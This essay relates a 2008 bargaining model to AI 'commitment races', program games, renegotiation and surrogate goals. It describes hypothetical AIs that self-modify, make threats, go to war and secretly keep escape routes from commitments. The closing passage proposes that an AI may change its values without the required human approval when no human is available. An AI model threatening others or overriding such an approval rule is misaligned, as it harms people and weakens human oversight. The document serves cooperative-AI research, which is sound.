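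In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes this fear for agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how they came to face those options. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat unless doing so would invite more threats later, and it makes threats whenever it expects the victim to yield. Kokotajlo compares two such agents to players of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out their steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

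In a commitment race, agents hurry to bind themselves before others do and risk making incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo worries that haste will produce bad commitments. In one of his examples, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying. When they meet years later, they go to war. Kokotajlo does not call this the default outcome, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing it.

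The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives a simpler example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has too.

Neither text mentions the 2008 paper. An earlier agenda from the Center, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), cites Schelling, Nash's demand game and Bagwell's theorem on noisy observation, but not Crawford or Ellingsen and Miettinen. The worry about AI agents therefore seems to have developed without the model. The model's relevance to that worry depends on how well their assumptions match.

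### A collision without a race

In the 2008 model, both sides choose once and at the same time, so neither can gain by acting sooner. Ellingsen and Miettinen's bargainers end up in conflict even after thinking the problem through, unlike Kokotajlo's agents, who do so because they commit before they have thought enough. In that respect the model is more worrying, since better reasoning would not help. But it doesn't show that AIs would hurry to commit. Chung and Wood's sequential model is better evidence for that, because in it the side that commits first can do far better than the side that responds.

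Kokotajlo adds that "first" need not refer to clock time. An agent moves second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so two agents can commit years apart, each unaware of the other's commitment. This makes the simultaneous choice in the 2008 model less artificial.

AI agents may even choose not to learn about each other's commitments. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can each decide whether to receive this information. Alice might refuse it to show Bob that committing early and aggressively could not influence her. If Bob did the same, each would choose without seeing the other's commitment, as in the 2008 model. Clifton points out that transparency can help or hurt. Close observation makes it harder for a country to build a doomsday device in secret, but a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to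 throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

DiGiovanni also thinks a good theory of AI bargaining should not assume that agents reach an equilibrium. The 2008 result meets this requirement because it relies on iterated strict dominance. But it assumes that agents maximise their expected payoffs, while DiGiovanni's model leaves open whether AIs would do so.

### Cost, reliability and permanence

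In the model, conflict occurs only if the cost of attempting a commitment is small relative to the pie. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), a post associated with the Center, argues that others might not believe it. If advanced AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may be as hard for each other to read as human brains are. A much more powerful arbitrator could check their commitments, but running it might cost more than the resulting agreements are worth. This would be less of an obstacle at higher stakes, unless the cost of checking rose with them.

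The post also argues that promises are easier to establish than threats, because verification often requires the other side's help. A trading partner has a reason to help check a promise, while the target of a threat may prefer not to check it. In the 2008 model, a successful commitment always makes an unbound opponent give way. If the opponent can refuse to check, an AI could bind itself and still gain nothing. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because others can understand them from outside. A system that retaliates when its sensors detect an attack is well suited to threats, though bad weather has almost caused such systems to launch by mistake.

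In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, even slightly unreliable commitments can lead both sides to demand everything, whereas commitments that never fail allow one side to take everything without conflict. DiGiovanni's model assumes, as a simplification, that all commitments are fully credible, so it leaves out this difference. Clifton treats the choice whether to commit to a threat as a game of Chicken, which has lopsided outcomes like those in the 2008 model when commitments never fail. Clifton argues that this remains true when each side is unsure whether the other has a working commitment device, provided the stakes are high enough.

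The difference lies mainly in how bad conflict is. In the 2008 model, it leaves each side with nothing, which is no worse than yielding to a demand for everything. In Chicken, a crash is much worse than swerving. The model can be extended by supposing that conflict also does damage L to each side, measured in pies. If the other side is expected to demand everything, doing the same now pays only if

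q(1−q)(1−y) > c + q²L.

In the earlier example with a success probability of 0.9, this fails once L exceeds about 0.043, so yielding is the better reply if each side would lose a twentieth of the pie in a war. If commitments succeed only half the time, the limit on L rises to 0.46, because both sides' commitments are less likely to succeed at once.

A catastrophic war between AIs would probably do much more damage than that. If L is 1, so that each side loses as much from war as the whole pie is worth, the game becomes Chicken. One side may demand everything while the other yields. If both randomise instead, each demands everything about 36% of the time, they fight about 11% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 0.34. So the prediction that both sides must demand everything applies best to disputes in which conflict wastes the prize and does little other harm. In the wars that the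 Center fears most, conflict is still possible but is not the only possible outcome.

In the 2008 model, an AI that could withdraw its demand on discovering a clash would escape the conflict. The Center doubts that AIs would always choose to keep that option. An AI might expect others to exploit a revocable demand by asking for more, and so stick to an unconditional one. An AI that wanted to make its commitment permanent might also fail, because an intelligent agent can often secretly arrange a way out in advance. If commitments eventually lapse, Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2014 model suggests a costly delay and then a deal, but the deal would not undo any irreversible damage done in the meantime.

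### Refusing to reward commitments

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into such races. If someone committed to demanding $6 out of $10 and Yudkowsky thought $5 was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below five in six. The demand would then earn slightly less than $5 on average, so the other person would gain nothing by committing to it, however early.

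In the 2008 model, an unbound side always accepts whatever the other leaves. Suppose instead that Anna knows Ben would reject a demand for everything more than half the time. Even if her attempt to commit to that demand had a 0.9 chance of success, it would bring her less than 0.49, compared with 0.5 if she stayed flexible. It could then be stable for both to stay flexible. But Ben must convince Anna of his policy before she commits, and he must stick to it even when accepting a small share would leave him better off. His policy is therefore also a kind of commitment.

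Kokotajlo replied that agents who reason in Yudkowsky's way are not consequentialists in Kokotajlo's narrow sense. He agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was not confident that the AIs people build would. In standard game theory, a rational player chooses the best response to whatever the other side does. Developers might design an AI to reason this way, or the AI might learn to do so at an early stage.

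Another commenter objected that the exploiters could reason the same way. If they feared losing bargaining power by compromising, they might adopt their own rule against giving in. They would then carry out the threat even though it no longer benefited anyone. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen, though he still expected AIs to cooperate better than humans do.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. It imagines distant superintelligences that learn about each other's commitments by simulating each other. Each can take its time, as long as it chooses its own commitment before it simulates the other. To limit the damage if their demands overlap, each commits to a graduated punishment. It destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share that its own demand leaves, plus half a percentage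 point for every point by which its own share falls short of that demand.

If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. If both demand 60%, as in the Center's example, the same rule leaves each with 20%, and if both demand two thirds, each gets nothing. The scheme therefore works only if the demands are nearly compatible. The post's author expects superintelligent agents to guess each other's demands well enough to achieve this. In the 2008 model, however, bargainers can demand everything even when they guess well.

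The author began to doubt the solution within days. On 13 April, they gave it a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, they reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might gain by making an exception for opponents who had issued an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. Yielding to these opponents would not encourage more ultimatums, since they could not have known that theirs would work. But rigid ultimatums might then succeed, and the race could return. The author still thought graduated punishment could keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

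### Conditional commitments

The commitments in the 2008 model are unilateral and unconditional. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes these from multilateral commitments, which need the consent of several parties, and from conditional ones, which depend on events or on what others do. The conditional commitments that matter most here depend on the other side's commitments.

Programs that can read each other's code can solve a prisoner's dilemma, as Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 program games show. Suppose Anna and Ben each submit a program to bargain for them, and each program can read the other before bargaining. Anna's program stays flexible if Ben's is identical, and otherwise tries to commit to demanding the whole pie. If Ben submits the same program, each gets half. If he submits one that always tries to commit to demanding the whole pie, hers does too, and he gets 0.085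 of the pie on average. No other program gets him more than that, so neither of them gains by switching.

This requires each side to reveal its program. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) consider that potentially impractical and propose an alternative in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. Every agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if everyone commits. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and AI agents can learn when to commit through training. Because everyone must consent, no agent can use this device to force a demand on another, but an agent with a separate way to commit unilaterally still could.

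Reading each other's programs also doesn't settle who gets the better deal. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) illustrate this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* with two AI assistants that schedule a meeting. The first number in each cell is the first principal's payoff.

| | Second assistant picks slot 1 | Second assistant picks slot 2 | Second assistant picks slot 3 |
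|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First assistant picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First assistant picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each principal might expect the other to submit a program that asks for its favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never does. The best reply to such a program is a stubborn one that never gives way. If both principals reason this way, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens. It fails even though the programs could have made conditional commitments, because each principal was wrong about what the other would submit.

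### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The aim is to make failed bargaining less harmful without changing what anyone demands. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists the idea as a possible remedy for coordination failures.

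One method is renegotiation, in which each side wraps its original program in a second program, the wrapper. The wrapper checks whether the other side's program can also renegotiate. If so, it computes how the two original programs would play against each other. If that outcome is wasteful and both wrappers propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, the original programs run. In the scheduling example, both wrappers could replace a clash with slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

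A simulated war works in a similar way. Clifton describes two countries that would fight over an indivisible territory and that agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose the territory is worth 10, the first country would win 60% of the time, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. War is worth 4 to the first country and 2 to the second. If they award the territory by a lottery with the same odds, the lottery is worth 6 and 4, because neither suffers the losses from fighting.

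In the earlier example from the 2008 model, with a success probability of 0.9, suppose a fallback gives each side 0.3 instead of 0, but only when both are bound to incompatible demands. If both sides demand everything, they still clash 81% of the time, but each side's average payoff rises from 0.085 to about 0.33. Demanding everything also remains the best reply to an opponent who does so.

Reaching such a fallback is a separate problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to get the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, this guarantees each principal a payoff of 1. When two sides divide a pie, an efficient outcome can give either side nothing, so the guarantee is zero. That is no better than conflict in the 2008 model, but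 it is an improvement when war is worse than surrender.

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. A potential victim builds a representative that also cares about something the victim does not, such as a meaningless object. In Clifton's example, carrying out a threat against the victim's real goal lowers the victim's payoff by 10 and the threatener's by 2. Carrying out a threat against the surrogate lowers only the threatener's payoff, by 1.9. The threatener therefore prefers to target the surrogate, as long as the representative is just as likely to give in. If the representative refuses, the threatener destroys something the victim never valued.

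### What could prevent their use

The Center expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. One obstacle is that making conflict less harmful may encourage larger demands, and the extended 2008 model shows how serious this could be. When war does each side damage equal to the value of the pie and both randomise, each side's average payoff is 0.34. If an agreement removed that damage and their demands stayed the same, the average would rise to 0.44. But if they chose their demands knowing that conflict had become less harmful, they would be back in the original 2008 game, where each averages only 0.085.

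An AI might therefore refuse to take part unless it can verify that its participation won't lead the other side to demand more. The Center calls this condition participation independence. Some researchers favour a stricter condition, under which an agent must make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not participate. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safe Pareto improvement, meets the first condition but not the second.

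AIs might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result avoids this, but only if agents commit independently, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and do not expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center is investigating whether the result holds without these assumptions. One unresolved question is what happens when one side commits first.

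AIs or their developers might make crude early commitments that leave no room for renegotiation. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, because an agent with no stake in the threatened object could set its demands too high.

Even a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. In one of the Center's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give that approval. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.
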